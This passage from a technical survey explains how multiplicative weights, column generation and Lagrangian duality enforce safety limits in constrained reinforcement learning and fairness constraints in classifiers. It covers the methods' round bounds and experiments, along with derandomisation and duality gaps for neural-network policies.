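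If no such policy exists, the weights are a proof that the constraints contradict each other, much as in Farkas' lemma. Suppose the reward target is 6, with a weight of 4/9 on the target and 5/9 on the cost limit. Safe and Fast then each have a weighted violation of 4/9, and Middle has a weighted violation of 8/9. Every mixture of the three therefore has a positive weighted violation, so none can meet both constraints.

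The width ρ is the largest amount by which any of the oracle's answers can miss or overfulfil a constraint. If the oracle succeeds in every round, the regret bound implies that the average answer violates each constraint by at most

$$\rho\left(\eta + \frac{\ln m}{\eta T}\right).$$

To bring this down to a tolerance ε, one can set η to $\varepsilon/(2\rho)$ and run

$$T = \frac{4\rho^2 \ln m}{\varepsilon^2}$$

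rounds. The number of constraints matters little. Going from 2 constraints to 16 multiplies the number of rounds by four, the same as halving the tolerance. For the robot, the reward can miss its target of 5 by at most 5, so the width is 5, and a tolerance of 0.1 requires about 6,900 rounds. At the 23 core hours per training run that Spoor and colleagues needed, this would take about 159,000 core hours. The formula covers the worst case, however. In the worked example, with its larger step size, the average cost came within 0.1 of the limit after about 80 rounds.

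Safety limits on rare events can have a very large width, ρ. If a robot may collide in at most 1 run in 100 and an untrained policy collides every time, its collision rate is 100 times the limit. Arora and colleagues show that when the constrained quantities can't be negative, the number of rounds grows with ρ instead of ρ², if violations are measured as a fraction of the limit. With two such limits and a tolerance of 10 percent of each, their formula still gives about 55,000 rounds.

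Garg and Könemann avoided this problem for network flows. In each round, their algorithm sends only as much flow along a path as its narrowest link can carry, rather than the full flow, so no single round overloads a link. The counterpart for policies would be to give a smaller share of the mixture to a policy that far exceeds a limit.

### Learning from an expert

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, used multiplicative weights to learn a policy from an expert's behaviour when nobody can write down the reward. They kept Abbeel and Ng's assumption that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, and also assumed that the developer knows whether each feature raises or lowers the reward.

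The MWAL algorithm requires the learner to do at least as well as the expert on every feature, with one constraint per feature. The weights on these constraints define a reward function, and the oracle is any standard planning method that finds a good policy for it. The algorithm then estimates how the new policy scores on each feature and shifts weight towards the features where it does worst compared with the expert. At the end, it returns an even mixture of all the policies.

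The mixture is guaranteed to be nearly as good as the expert under every reward function of the assumed form, and it can be better. Abbeel and Ng's method aims to match the expert's features, so it copies the expert's faults too. With $k$ features, the number of rounds MWAL needs grows as $\ln k$, compared with $k \ln k$ in the earlier analysis. But the constants are large, so with three features, a discount factor of 0.9 and an error parameter of 0.1, the formula gives about 49,000 rounds.

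Syed and Schapire tested both methods in a simulator where a car drives through traffic on a three-lane highway. One expert drove fast and ignored collisions. Another drove slowly and tried to hit other cars and leave the road.

| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Abbeel and Ng's method | fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| MWAL | fast | 0.5 | 0 |
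| Bad expert | slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Abbeel and Ng's method | slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| MWAL | medium | 0 | 0 |
| MWAL without an expert | medium | 0 | 0 |

The bad expert didn't help, since MWAL drove just as well without an expert. The improvement came from the developer's knowledge that speed is good and that collisions and leaving the road are bad. If the developer is unsure whether a feature is good or bad, Syed and Schapire recommend including both the feature and its negative. If every feature is paired with its negative, the method can only imitate the expert.

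At least one policy in the mixture must be at least as good as the mixture under the true reward, because an average can't exceed all of its members. This doesn't hold when the reward is combined with a separate safety limit, as the fair coin between Safe and Fast shows.

### Learning from recorded data

In many settings, developers have records of past behaviour but can't let an unfinished policy act. In *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019) train policies entirely from such records, adapting an approach that others had developed for fair classifiers. They update the weights on the constraints by exponentiated gradient, another name for multiplicative weights with exponential factors, and include the same kind of dummy constraint as in the robot example.

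Their oracle is fitted Q iteration. Each data entry contains a state, an action, its costs and the next state. A regression model learns to predict the total cost of each action, including the weighted constraint costs. Its training target is the recorded cost plus the discounted cost that the previous version of the model predicts for the lowest-cost action in the next state. After many repetitions, the policy takes the action with the lowest predicted cost.

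The price update also depends on how far each new policy exceeds the limits, which the developer can't measure by running the policy. Le and colleagues estimate this with a second regression, fitted Q evaluation. It works like the first, but uses the action the new policy would take in the next state instead of the lowest-cost action.

The algorithm stops when the estimated gap between its upper and lower bounds is at most ω. This takes at most $16B^2G^2\ln(m+1)/\omega^2$ rounds, where $G$ is the largest possible constraint cost. A higher price cap $B$ strengthens the guarantee that the policy will meet its limits, but doubling it quadruples the maximum number of rounds. Le and colleagues also bound the true performance of the final mixture, and few methods with learned oracles have such a bound. It assumes that the regression models are flexible enough and that the data cover the situations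 the new policies would reach. Without that coverage, the amount of data needed can grow exponentially, as in a task where only one exact sequence of actions opens a lock.

In a small test, an agent had to cross an 8 × 8 grid without stepping into a hole. The training data were 5,000 runs of a policy that took the shortest path but sometimes chose a wrong action at random. The limit on the expected cost of stepping into holes was 0.1, about three quarters of that policy's expected cost. The learned mixture of policies stayed within the limit throughout training and eventually reached the goal about as well as a policy trained online without the limit.

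The harder test was a racing game in which the policy saw only 96 × 96 pixel images. It learned from about 1,500 runs and had to keep both its braking and its distance from the lane centre within 75 percent of an unconstrained policy's. The mixture exceeded the braking limit in early rounds, then met both limits while performing about as well as the unconstrained policy on the main objective. Le and colleagues also used the prices their method had found as fixed penalties in single training runs. These runs produced policies that did well on the main objective but failed to meet the limits acceptably. They used a different learning algorithm, however, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of averaging.

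### Beyond upper limits

A developer may have a requirement that isn't an upper limit on a cost, such as having a robot explore a map evenly. *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues, 2019) handles any requirement that a policy's average measurements lie in a convex set, meaning a set that contains every mixture of its members. Its algorithm, ApproPO, plays the same repeated game, but the price player uses gradient steps instead of multiplicative weights. Any method with low regret would work. Exponentiated gradient, a form of multiplicative weights, has a better regret bound when the number of constraints $m$ is large, because the bound grows with $\sqrt{\ln m}$ rather than the $\sqrt{m}$ of gradient steps.

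Any reinforcement learning algorithm can be the oracle. Miryoosefi and colleagues prove that, over $T$ rounds, the distance between the mixture's measurements and the required set approaches the smallest possible distance at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$. Errors in the oracle's answers and in the policies' measurements add to this distance, and more rounds don't remove them. Overestimating a policy's safety is therefore as harmful here as in column generation.

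The experiments with ApproPO used a grid where a Mars rover must reach a goal without hitting rocks, with a limit of 0.2 on the discounted probability of a crash. After about 8,000 steps in the environment, ApproPO met the limit with a reward similar to that of RCPO, the two-timescale method described earlier. ApproPO also met a requirement to spread visits evenly over part of the grid, which RCPO can't enforce. The task was small, and the policy networks had only 8,704 parameters.

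ApproPO also avoids training a new policy in every round. It stores each policy with its measurements. When the constraint weights change, it first checks whether a stored policy is good enough, and if none is, it continues training from the best one. For the robot with a reward target of 5, Fast is good enough at every constraint weight up to 1.25 and Safe at every weight from 1.25 upwards, so the developer would need only two training runs, however often the weight changed.

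### When column generation is faster

With Safe and Fast stored, the developer could also get the fair coin immediately by solving column generation's master problem. But on some larger problems, both methods need many oracle calls. Klein and Young's *On the Number of Iterations for Dantzig-Wolfe Optimization and Packing-Covering Approximation Algorithms* studies all methods that learn about the feasible solutions only by asking an oracle for the best one at given prices. These include column generation, Benders decomposition and Held and Karp's method. The paper constructs random problems with $m$ constraints and about $\sqrt{m}$ candidate solutions, and proves that a mixture of too few candidates almost certainly breaks some constraint by more than the tolerance. The methods therefore need on the order of $\rho \ln m / \varepsilon^2$ oracle calls on these problems, which matches the best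 guarantee for multiplicative weights.

The proof requires $\rho/\varepsilon^2$ to be smaller than about $\sqrt{m}$. Ignoring constant factors, a width of 3 and a tolerance of 10 percent would require about 90,000 constraints. A developer with three safety limits has far fewer, so the lower bound is no reason to expect column generation to be slow for them.

A developer can also use a linear program to shrink the mixture that multiplicative weights produces. After 1,000 rounds of neural training, the mixture may contain 1,000 different networks. Using each network's measured reward and costs, the program reweights the networks to maximize average reward without exceeding the original mixture's average costs. With three safety limits, a corner solution keeps at most four networks and earns at least as much measured reward as the full mixture.

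## How were these methods adapted to fairness constraints?

A bank that trains a classifier to approve or reject loans may want it to approve similar shares of men and women. This fairness requirement limits averages over groups of people, much as a safety limit caps the average harm a policy causes. Researchers have enforced such requirements with multiplicative weights, constraint generation and column generation. A classifier makes one decision per person instead of a sequence, so its developer can measure every constraint directly on the training data.

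### Parity as a linear constraint

Let $p$ be the share of all applicants that the classifier approves, and $p_a$ the share it approves in group $a$. Demographic parity requires every group to have the same approval rate as the population:

$$p_a = p \quad \text{for every group } a.$$

Demographic parity has two known flaws. A bank could satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and at random in the other, as long as the approval rates match. And if the groups repay at different rates, even a classifier that predicts repayment perfectly violates it. Equalised odds avoids both problems by comparing only people with the same outcome:

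$$p_{a,y} = p_y \quad \text{for every } a \text{ and } y,$$

where $y$ is 1 for people who would repay and 0 for people who would default, $p_y$ is the approval rate among everybody with outcome $y$, and $p_{a,y}$ is the rate among those of them in group $a$. People who would repay must then have the same chance of approval in every group, and so must people who would default.

Each equation becomes two inequalities, one for each direction, and the developer can allow some slack $c$ in both. The slack applies to the distance between a group and the average, so two groups on opposite sides of the average can differ by up to $2c$. An infosheet in *BiMi Sheets* (2025) documents this for a version of the method in the software toolkit AIF360.

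These constraints are linear in the probabilities of a mixture. Suppose one classifier approves 60 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B, and another approves 45 and 55 percent. If a fair coin flip decides which classifier to use, the expected approval rates are the averages, 52.5 and 47.5 percent. Mixing classifiers is also simpler than mixing policies. Each person gets only one decision, so averaging the approval probabilities gives the same result as choosing a classifier at random.

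Some definitions of fairness don't fit this form. Predictive parity, for example, requires the same share of approved applicants to repay in every group. Calculating that share means dividing by the number of approved applicants, which depends on the classifier and so changes with the mixture.

### Fairness through ordinary classifiers

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, solve the problem

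$$\min_Q \; \mathrm{err}(Q) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \gamma_k(Q) \le c_k \quad \text{for every constraint } k,$$

where $Q$ is a mixture of classifiers, $\mathrm{err}(Q)$ is its share of wrong decisions and $\gamma_k(Q)$ is the difference that constraint $k$ limits. They treat it as a game between a player who chooses classifiers and a player who chooses multipliers. The multipliers follow exponentiated gradient, as in the robot example, with a dummy constraint and a cap $B$ on their sum.

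In each round, the algorithm trains a classifier to minimise error plus fairness violations weighted by the current multipliers, then updates the multipliers. It stops when neither the player choosing classifiers nor the player choosing multipliers could gain more than a tolerance ν by departing from its average choice, and returns an even mixture of all the classifiers.

The oracle is any learning algorithm that accepts a separate cost for each possible decision on each training example. The definition of fairness doesn't have to be built into the algorithm, because the multipliers affect only these costs. Suppose the groups are equally large and the constraint on group A's excess approvals has a multiplier of 0.1. Approving a member of A then costs 0.1 more, and approving a member of B costs 0.1 less. Without the multiplier, the best classifier approves everyone whose chance of repaying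 is above 50 percent. With the multiplier, the best classifier that has group membership as an input uses a threshold of 55 percent for A and 45 percent for B.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that, apart from sampling error, the final mixture $\hat Q$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{err}(\hat Q) \le \mathrm{err}(Q^*) + 2\nu \qquad \text{and} \qquad \gamma_k(\hat Q) \le c_k + \frac{1 + 2\nu}{B},$$

where $Q^*$ is the best mixture that meets the constraints. The second bound holds because the multiplier player could put the whole of $B$ on the most violated constraint. If the violation is $v$, this adds $Bv$ to the mixture's error, and the total can exceed the error of $Q^*$ by at most 2ν. No error rate is above 1, so $Bv$ is at most $1 + 2\nu$. Unlike the bound for the robot, this one doesn't involve the correct multiplier, so the developer needn't know it or find a solution with room to spare.

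For demographic parity, the worst-case number of rounds is $16B^2 \ln(2n_A + 1)/\nu^2$, where $n_A$ is the number of groups. With two groups, a $B$ of 100 and a $\nu$ of 0.01, the violation is at most about one percentage point, but the algorithm could take up to 2.6 billion rounds.

The experiments used logistic regression and boosted decision trees on four main datasets. The tasks were to predict high incomes in the Adult census data (48,842 people), repeat offences in the COMPAS data (7,918), success in the bar exam (20,649) and prestigious occupations in a Dutch census (60,420). On test data, the method matched or beat three earlier ones nearly everywhere. Reweighting the training examples often left a substantial disparity. Adjusting a finished classifier's decisions by group removed the disparity but sometimes caused more errors. Most methods could remove much of the disparity with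 little loss of accuracy, though errors rose more noticeably on the Dutch data.

### Auditing many subgroups

A classifier can be fair to each group the developer lists but unfair to intersections of those groups. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. A classifier that approves exactly the Black men and the white women approves half of each race and half of each gender, but it rejects every Black woman and every white man.

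The problem also occurs with real data. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites experiments from 2019 in which common fairness methods often met the constraints for single attributes while substantially violating them for intersections of attributes.

Kearns and colleagues therefore impose a constraint on every subgroup $g$ in a large family, such as all combinations of protected attributes. For approval rates, the constraint is

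$$\Pr[g] \cdot \bigl|\,\text{approval rate in } g - \text{overall approval rate}\,\bigr| \le \gamma.$$

In the example, Black women are a quarter of the population and their approval rate is 50 points below average, so the left side of the constraint is 0.125. Multiplying by the group's size loosens the constraint for small groups, whose rates are hard to estimate, but it can also leave them weakly protected. At a γ of 0.025, the approval rate of a subgroup with 5 percent of the population can still be 50 points from the average.

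With $d$ yes-or-no attributes there are at least $2^d$ subgroups, too many to give each its own multiplier. Kearns and colleagues replace the multiplier player with an auditor that finds the subgroup with the largest violation and puts all the multiplier weight on it.

Finding that subgroup is a learning problem, because membership in a subgroup with an unusual approval rate helps to predict the classifier's decisions. In the example, neither race nor gender alone predicts the decisions better than a coin toss, but the rule "approved if a Black man, otherwise rejected" is right for three quarters of the population. An auditor can therefore train a second model to predict the decisions from the protected attributes. Kearns and colleagues prove that auditing is as hard as weak agnostic learning, which means finding a rule that beats guessing even if no rule is perfect. Probably no efficient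 algorithm exists for the worst case, even for simple families of subgroups, but ordinary learning methods often work on real data.

Operations researchers call this step separation. It means finding a constraint that a proposed solution violates or showing that there is none. Cutting-plane methods, like the constraint generation described earlier, add that constraint to the master problem. The auditor instead attaches a penalty to violating it, and the learner responds to the average of all the penalties so far.

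An oracle that misses something does more harm in fairness auditing than in column generation. The robot lost reward when its oracle missed Fast, but it stayed within its limit. If an auditor misses a subgroup, the developer concludes that an unfair classifier is fair.

Kearns and colleagues give an algorithm that provably needs only a polynomial number of steps if its oracles are exact. In their experiment they used a simpler algorithm, fictitious play, in which each player responds to the other's average past choice. Fictitious play is guaranteed to converge only in the limit. They predicted which of 1,994 US communities had high rates of violent crime, using a dataset with 18 protected attributes, mostly about race. The constraints limited differences in false positive rates, the share of low-crime communities that the classifier wrongly labelled high-crime. Both players used linear rules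 fitted by regression.

Error and unfairness fluctuated at first, and most runs had roughly converged after 8,000 rounds. The results ranged from an error of 21 percent with no measured unfairness to an error of 12 percent with an unfairness of 0.025. Labelling every community low-crime would give an error of 30 percent. These figures come from the training data, and "no measured unfairness" means only that the regression found none. The theory adds little assurance here, because the bound on excess violation is again $(1 + 2\nu)/B$. Kearns and colleagues set the cap $B$ to 10, so the bound is at least 0.1, four times the largest unfairness in that range.

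### Rates without gradients

Agarwal and colleagues assume an oracle that can minimise error plus a weighted sum of constraint violations. For a neural network, that oracle is gradient descent, which can't use approval rates directly. The network gives each person a score and approves those with a score of zero or more. A tiny change in the weights usually changes no decision, so the approval rate stays the same and its gradient is zero.

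The common solution is to replace the count of approvals with a smooth or piecewise linear function. The hinge function counts a person with score $s$ as $\max(0, 1+s)$ approvals. Suppose a group's approval rate may not exceed 10 percent, and that 5 of its 100 members have a score of 1 while the other 95 have a score of −0.9. The true rate is 5 percent, but the hinge function gives 19.5 percent, so the multiplier would keep rising even though the classifier is well within the limit.

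In *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018) observe that only the network needs a gradient. Updating a multiplier only requires evaluating the constraint, which is easy to do by counting approvals. Their proxy-Lagrangian method trains the network on the hinge function but updates the multipliers using the true rates. In the example, the multiplier falls because 5 percent is below 10 percent.

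The two players now have different objectives, so the game is no longer zero-sum, and the usual regret argument isn't enough. Cotter and colleagues require the multiplier player to have low swap regret. Unlike ordinary regret, swap regret also counts what the player could have gained from systematic replacements, such as putting weight on constraint 2 whenever it had put it on constraint 1. With an accurate oracle for the network, the resulting mixture nearly meets the true constraints, and its error is close to that of the best model that meets the stricter hinge constraints.

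Cotter and colleagues also shrink the mixture to at most $m+1$ models for $m$ constraints. They use the same kind of linear program that can shrink a mixture of policies. Its inputs are each model's training error and true constraint violations.

They tested the method on seven datasets, three of them with small neural networks of 10 to 32 hidden units. The table shows two of these. For COMPAS, the constraints limited how far the rate of correctly predicted reoffending in any of four groups could exceed the overall rate. In the other task, from Google, the network predicted whether two descriptions referred to the same business. It had to recognise at least 95 percent of true matches in each of 16 countries and meet three further constraints. The violation is how far, in percentage points, the model misses the constraint it violates most.

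| Task and method | Test error | Training violation | Test violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, no constraints | 31.1% | 11.5 | 10.8 |
| COMPAS, hinge for both players, shrunk | 36.8% | 0.0 | 2.8 |
| COMPAS, proxy method, full mixture | 32.2% | 2.6 | 5.5 |
| COMPAS, proxy method, shrunk | 31.7% | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| Businesses, no constraints | 15.2% | 17.3 | 23.6 |
| Businesses, hinge for both players, shrunk | 25.4% | 0.0 | 2.8 |
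| Businesses, proxy method, full mixture | 17.6% | 9.5 | 19.3 |
| Businesses, proxy method, shrunk | 19.8% | 0.0 | 9.0 |

On COMPAS, the shrunk proxy mixture removed most of the violation and added less than one point of error. On the business task, the mixture met every constraint in training but missed one by 9 points on new data, probably because some countries had few examples. On the Adult data, shrinking gave no benefit on new data. The test violation was 5.6 points, the same as without constraints, and one constraint was based on only 345 training examples.

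A simpler variant, which uses ordinary regret and has no guarantee, did about as well on most tasks. Its shrunk mixture had a lower training error than the hinge version's on six of the seven datasets, and its violation was no larger. On test data the comparison was less clear, because fewer violations often came with more errors.

Evidence for larger networks is still limited. In 2025, Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues wrote in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* that there was still no standard method for training deep networks under constraints. They built a benchmark from US census data and compared three recent, previously unimplemented algorithms on it. *humancompatible.train* (2025) provides several such algorithms in a software package and compares two of them on a fairness task.

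### Fair rule sets

Column generation can also produce a single classifier that people can read. *Interpretable and Fair Boolean Rule Sets via Column Generation* (Lawless, Dash and colleagues, 2021) adds fairness constraints to a method from *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation* (Dash, Günlük and Wei, 2018). The resulting classifiers consist of rules such as "at least three prior offences and aged 45 or under", and predict a repeat offence if any rule applies.

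Each possible rule is a column in the master problem, which is to choose rules that make few errors, subject to limits on their total length and on the differences in error rates between groups. The dual prices give the value of catching each reoffender with a new rule. The pricing problem is then to find a rule for which the total value of the reoffenders it catches exceeds the penalties for its false alarms and length. This problem is NP-hard, so on larger datasets Lawless and colleagues use time limits and a heuristic search, without proving that the result is optimal.

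Early runs sometimes cycled, with the pricing problem repeatedly returning the same rule. The solver had automatically added an upper limit of 1 on each rule's weight, and the pricing problem did not account for this constraint's dual price. Removing the limit stopped the cycling.

The linear program's solution can be fractional, but each rule must be either in the set or out of it. Lawless and colleagues therefore finish by solving an integer program over the rules they have found. In one COMPAS example, the unconstrained rule set was 67.2 percent accurate, and the two groups' false negative rates differed by 20 percentage points and their false positive rates by 22. With the gaps limited to 5 points, accuracy was 65.1 percent and the gaps were 1 and 3.4 points.

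Across three datasets, the rule sets were the most accurate of the methods tested when the permitted unfairness was below 2.5 percent. The other methods included Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm with decision trees. On one dataset, however, those trees predicted the more common outcome for everyone even without fairness constraints, so the comparison there provides little evidence about the fairness methods.

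Both COMPAS rule sets also had the flaw that Kearns and colleagues describe. Neither ever predicted a repeat offence by a Black woman, so the false negative rate for Black women was 100 percent. Lawless and colleagues suggest treating each combination of race and gender as a separate group, which is practical for four groups but not for thousands.

### Identical people, different decisions

A randomised classifier can approve one applicant and reject another with an identical file. Cotter and colleagues acknowledge that this may feel less fair even when randomising improves the fairness statistics. Randomised classifiers are also harder to test and take more memory. *FIFA* (2022), which combines Agarwal and colleagues' approach with a training method for imbalanced data, notes that storing every intermediate model is less feasible when the models are very large.

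The random choice between classifiers affects only people on whom the classifiers in the mixture disagree. If two classifiers agree on 95 of 100 applicants, chance decides the outcome for the other five. The objection to randomizing therefore applies to fewer people, but it still holds for those five.

A developer can often avoid randomising. Agarwal and colleagues also tried a grid of fixed multipliers, trained one classifier for each and picked the best compromise. On test data these single classifiers came very close to the mixtures, although some didn't reach the lowest disparities in training. The grid is practical only when there are few constraints. With four groups, equalised odds requires a search in six dimensions, so trying ten values in each dimension would take a million training runs.

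Cotter and colleagues instead picked the best single model that training had produced. With the proxy method, the shrunk mixture never had both lower test error and lower test violation than this model. On COMPAS, the best network from the simpler variant had a test error of 31.0 percent and met every constraint, so it beat the shrunk proxy mixture on both measures. But no theorem ensures that such a model exists.

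The bank can also replace the coin flip with a fixed rule. A hash function can turn each applicant's file into a number between 0 and 1 that looks random, and the bank approves the applicant if the number is below their approval probability. Identical files then always get the same decision, and over many applicants the approval rates stay close to the mixture's.

Hashing still gives similar files unrelated numbers, so two nearly identical applicants with approval probabilities of 50 and 52 percent are treated differently about half of the time. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, prove that the earlier derandomisation method is almost as bad as possible in this respect. They also study a single random threshold for everybody, which has only a 2 percent chance of falling between 50 and 52 percent and separating these two applicants. However, a single threshold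 can greatly change the overall approval rate. If every applicant has a probability of 50 percent, the bank approves either all of them or none.

Wu and colleagues' method uses locality-sensitive hashing, which tends to give similar applicants' files the same number. If the randomised classifier treats similar people similarly, then with high probability the deterministic classifier built from it does too, up to a constant factor, and its decisions stay close to the original's in aggregate. The method needs a measure of similarity that has such a hash function, so the bank must first decide which differences between applicants matter.

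## Is the duality gap still zero when the policy is a neural network?

Column generation and multiplicative weights return mixtures of solutions, but most developers want to deploy a single network. In integer programming, a positive duality gap is normal when the answer must be a single solution. In constrained reinforcement learning, the gap is zero if any stochastic policy is allowed, and small if the network can closely approximate every such policy. However, a zero gap means only that the primal and dual problems have the same optimal value, so a network trained with the optimal multiplier can still violate the constraint.

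### The gap in integer programming

Geoffrion's 1974 analysis of Lagrangian relaxation shows which problem the relaxation actually solves. If $X$ is the set of allowed solutions and $\mathrm{conv}(X)$ the set of all their mixtures, then

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0} D(\lambda) \;=\; \max \bigl\{ J_r(x) \;:\; x \in \mathrm{conv}(X),\; J_c(x) \le d \bigr\}.$$

For a finite $X$, this is linear programming duality. The left side is the dual of the column generation master problem that includes every solution as a column.

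The delivery robot's gap is therefore the difference between its best mixture and its best single policy, and it depends on the limit.

| Limit | Best single policy | Reward | Best mixture's reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Safe | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | Middle | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 6 | Middle | 4 | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| 8 | Fast | 10 | 10 | 0 |

When mixing policies makes no sense, operations researchers close the gap by branching. At a limit of 4, one branch requires Fast, which is infeasible. The other forbids Fast, and the best mixture of Safe and Middle earns 4. The upper bound falls from 5 to 4, which proves that Middle is the best single policy. *A Finitely Convergent Duality Theory for Zero-One Integer Programming* (Bell and Shapiro, 1975) instead constructs a finite sequence of successively stronger dual problems, the last of which yields an optimal solution.

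Both approaches close the gap by lowering the bound to the reward a single solution can achieve. Allowing mixtures instead closes it by raising the reward to 5.

### Why random policies have no gap

A policy that randomises at every step can achieve the same results as a mixture of policies. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) uses this to prove that the gap is zero when rewards and costs are bounded, some policy stays strictly within every limit, and the developer may choose any randomised policy. The theorem also covers continuous states and actions, which the finite linear program does not. The result isn't obvious, because expected reward is not a concave function of the action probabilities. In the two-door example, averaging the probabilities of two policies did not average their results.

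The proof uses the perturbation function $P(d)$, the best achievable reward as a function of the limit $d$. Each Lagrange multiplier is the slope of a straight line that lies on or above the graph of $P$, and the dual bound is the lowest value that any such line takes at $d$. If $P$ is concave and strict feasibility holds, one of these lines touches the graph at $d$, so the bound equals $P(d)$ and the gap is zero.

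For single policies, the robot's graph is a staircase with height 0 for limits below 4, height 4 for limits from 4 to just below 8, and height 10 from 8 onward. A line that touches the graph at limit 4 and height 4 needs a slope of at most 1 to avoid passing below Safe, and at least 1.5 to avoid passing below Fast. No slope meets both conditions, so there is a duality gap.

To show that $P$ is concave when all random policies are allowed, Paternain and colleagues take the best policy for a limit $d_1$ and the best policy for a limit $d_2$, with occupancy measures $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$. The set of occupancy measures is convex, so for any weight $\mu$ between 0 and 1, some policy has the occupancy measure $\mu\nu_1 + (1-\mu)\nu_2$. Reward and cost are linear in the occupancy measure. This policy therefore costs at most $\mu d_1 + (1-\mu) d_2$, and its reward is the same weighted average of the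 two best rewards. Hence

$$P\bigl(\mu d_1 + (1-\mu) d_2\bigr) \;\ge\; \mu P(d_1) + (1-\mu) P(d_2).$$

The argument fails if the transition probabilities are uncertain and the policy must meet its limits in the worst case. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two states. The agent earns reward in one state and must spend enough time in the other, but the probability that its action moves it there is uncertain. Reward is lowest when that probability is high, while the constraint is hardest to meet when it is low. The graph of worst-case reward then bends inwards, and a duality gap opens as it does for Middle.

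In this example, choosing a policy by coin toss before the run would still reach the straight line, but the mixture can't be converted into one policy. The conversion depends on how often each state occurs, which differs between environments. A developer who trains one policy against a range of environments therefore can't rely on a zero gap. Ma and colleagues note, however, that price-based algorithms may still converge when the gap is positive.

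### How rich must the network be?

A network can't represent every random policy. Paternain and colleagues measure the shortfall by a number ε, the parametrisation gap. For every policy π, the network must have some setting θ of its weights for which

$$\max_s \sum_a \bigl|\pi(a \mid s) - \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\bigr| \;\le\; \varepsilon,$$

with an integral in place of the sum if actions are continuous. Small errors in each state add up over a run, because a wrong action leads to states that the original policy would have avoided. Each step adds at most ε to the difference, and discounting limits the total difference between the two occupancy measures to $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

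Suppose the reward per step is at most $B_r$ in size and the cost at most $B_c$. Let $P^*$ be the best reward of any policy within the limit, and $D_\theta^*$ the lowest value of the dual function when only the network's policies count. With one constraint, the bound is

$$P^* - \bigl(B_r + \lambda_\varepsilon B_c\bigr)\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} \;\le\; D_\theta^* \;\le\; P^*,$$

where $\lambda_\varepsilon$ is the optimal multiplier after the limit has been tightened by $B_c\,\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Paternain and colleagues state this for discounted totals, but their proof omits a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ when it converts frequencies into totals. The bound is correct for rewards and costs that include the factor $1-\gamma$, as in the linear program.

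The bound is small only if the network can match action probabilities very closely. With rewards and costs of at most 1 per step, a multiplier of 1.25 and a discount factor of 0.99, an ε of 0.01 allows an error of 2.25, which is more than the highest possible reward. Reducing the error to 0.05 requires an ε of about 0.0002. The network must be able to achieve this accuracy in every state, including states that rarely occur.

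The theorem's bound is least useful when the limit is strict, as it is when a developer wants harm to be very rare. At an ε of 0.0002, the tightened limit is 0.02 lower than the original. If the original limit is 0.01, or one collision per hundred steps, the tightened limit is negative and no policy can meet it. The multiplier $\lambda_\varepsilon$ is then infinite and the bound is uninformative.

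The bound compares the network's lowest dual value with $P^*$, so it can hold even when the network has a duality gap. A network that can represent only Safe, Middle and Fast has a lowest dual value of 5, equal to $P^*$, but its best policy within the limit earns 4, which leaves a gap of 1. If a network satisfies the ε condition, a similar argument shows that its gap is no larger than the error term. The network can imitate the best policy for the tightened limit while staying within the original limit, and this imitation earns at least the left side of the inequality.

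Few networks in use satisfy the condition. As Paternain and colleagues acknowledge, policy networks for continuous actions usually output only the mean of a distribution, and sometimes its variance. If the best policy passes an obstacle on the left or right with equal probability, a bell curve can cover one side or spread over the obstacle, but it can't match two narrow peaks. Applied work sometimes overlooks this limitation. *Safe and Sustainable Electric Bus Charging Scheduling with Constrained Hierarchical DRL* (2025) argues that its duality gap is approximately zero because deep networks can model any policy to within a stated accuracy. Some sufficiently large network can do so, but that doesn't give the value of ε for the network being trained.

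A robot that sees only camera images needs an even richer class of policies, because the best action can depend on everything it has seen. *A Strong Duality Result for Constrained POMDPs with Multiple Cooperative Agents* (2023) proves that the duality gap is zero for such problems, but its policies have a separate distribution over actions for every possible history, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the length of the run.

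Paternain and colleagues tested how the richness of the policy parametrization affects the duality gap in a grid where an agent had to reach a goal and avoid an unsafe bridge with 99 percent probability. When a shortest-path algorithm maximised the Lagrangian exactly, the gap fell almost to zero. With a single policy gradient step per multiplier update, it shrank more slowly. They then forced the policy to treat groups of neighbouring cells alike. The gap grew with the size of the groups, and with the largest groups the agent never learned to reach the goal.

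The theory also covers inexact training, provided every run comes within δ of the best Lagrangian value. The price search then ends with a dual value that exceeds $P^*$ by at most δ plus a term that shrinks with the step size and a chosen tolerance. Nobody knows δ for a typical neural training run. A run at a price of 0 that gets stuck on Middle instead of Fast misses the best Lagrangian value by 6.

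### Deterministic policies

Many engineers don't want a safety-critical system to act at random, but in finite problems, banning randomisation brings back the duality gap. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (Rozada, Ding and colleagues) proves that in continuous spaces the gap is zero even for deterministic policies, if some deterministic policy meets the limit with room to spare and no single state ever has a positive probability. Under this second condition, called non-atomicity, deterministic policies reach exactly the same combinations of reward and cost as random ones. Physical systems often satisfy non-atomicity because small disturbances leave each exact state with zero probability.

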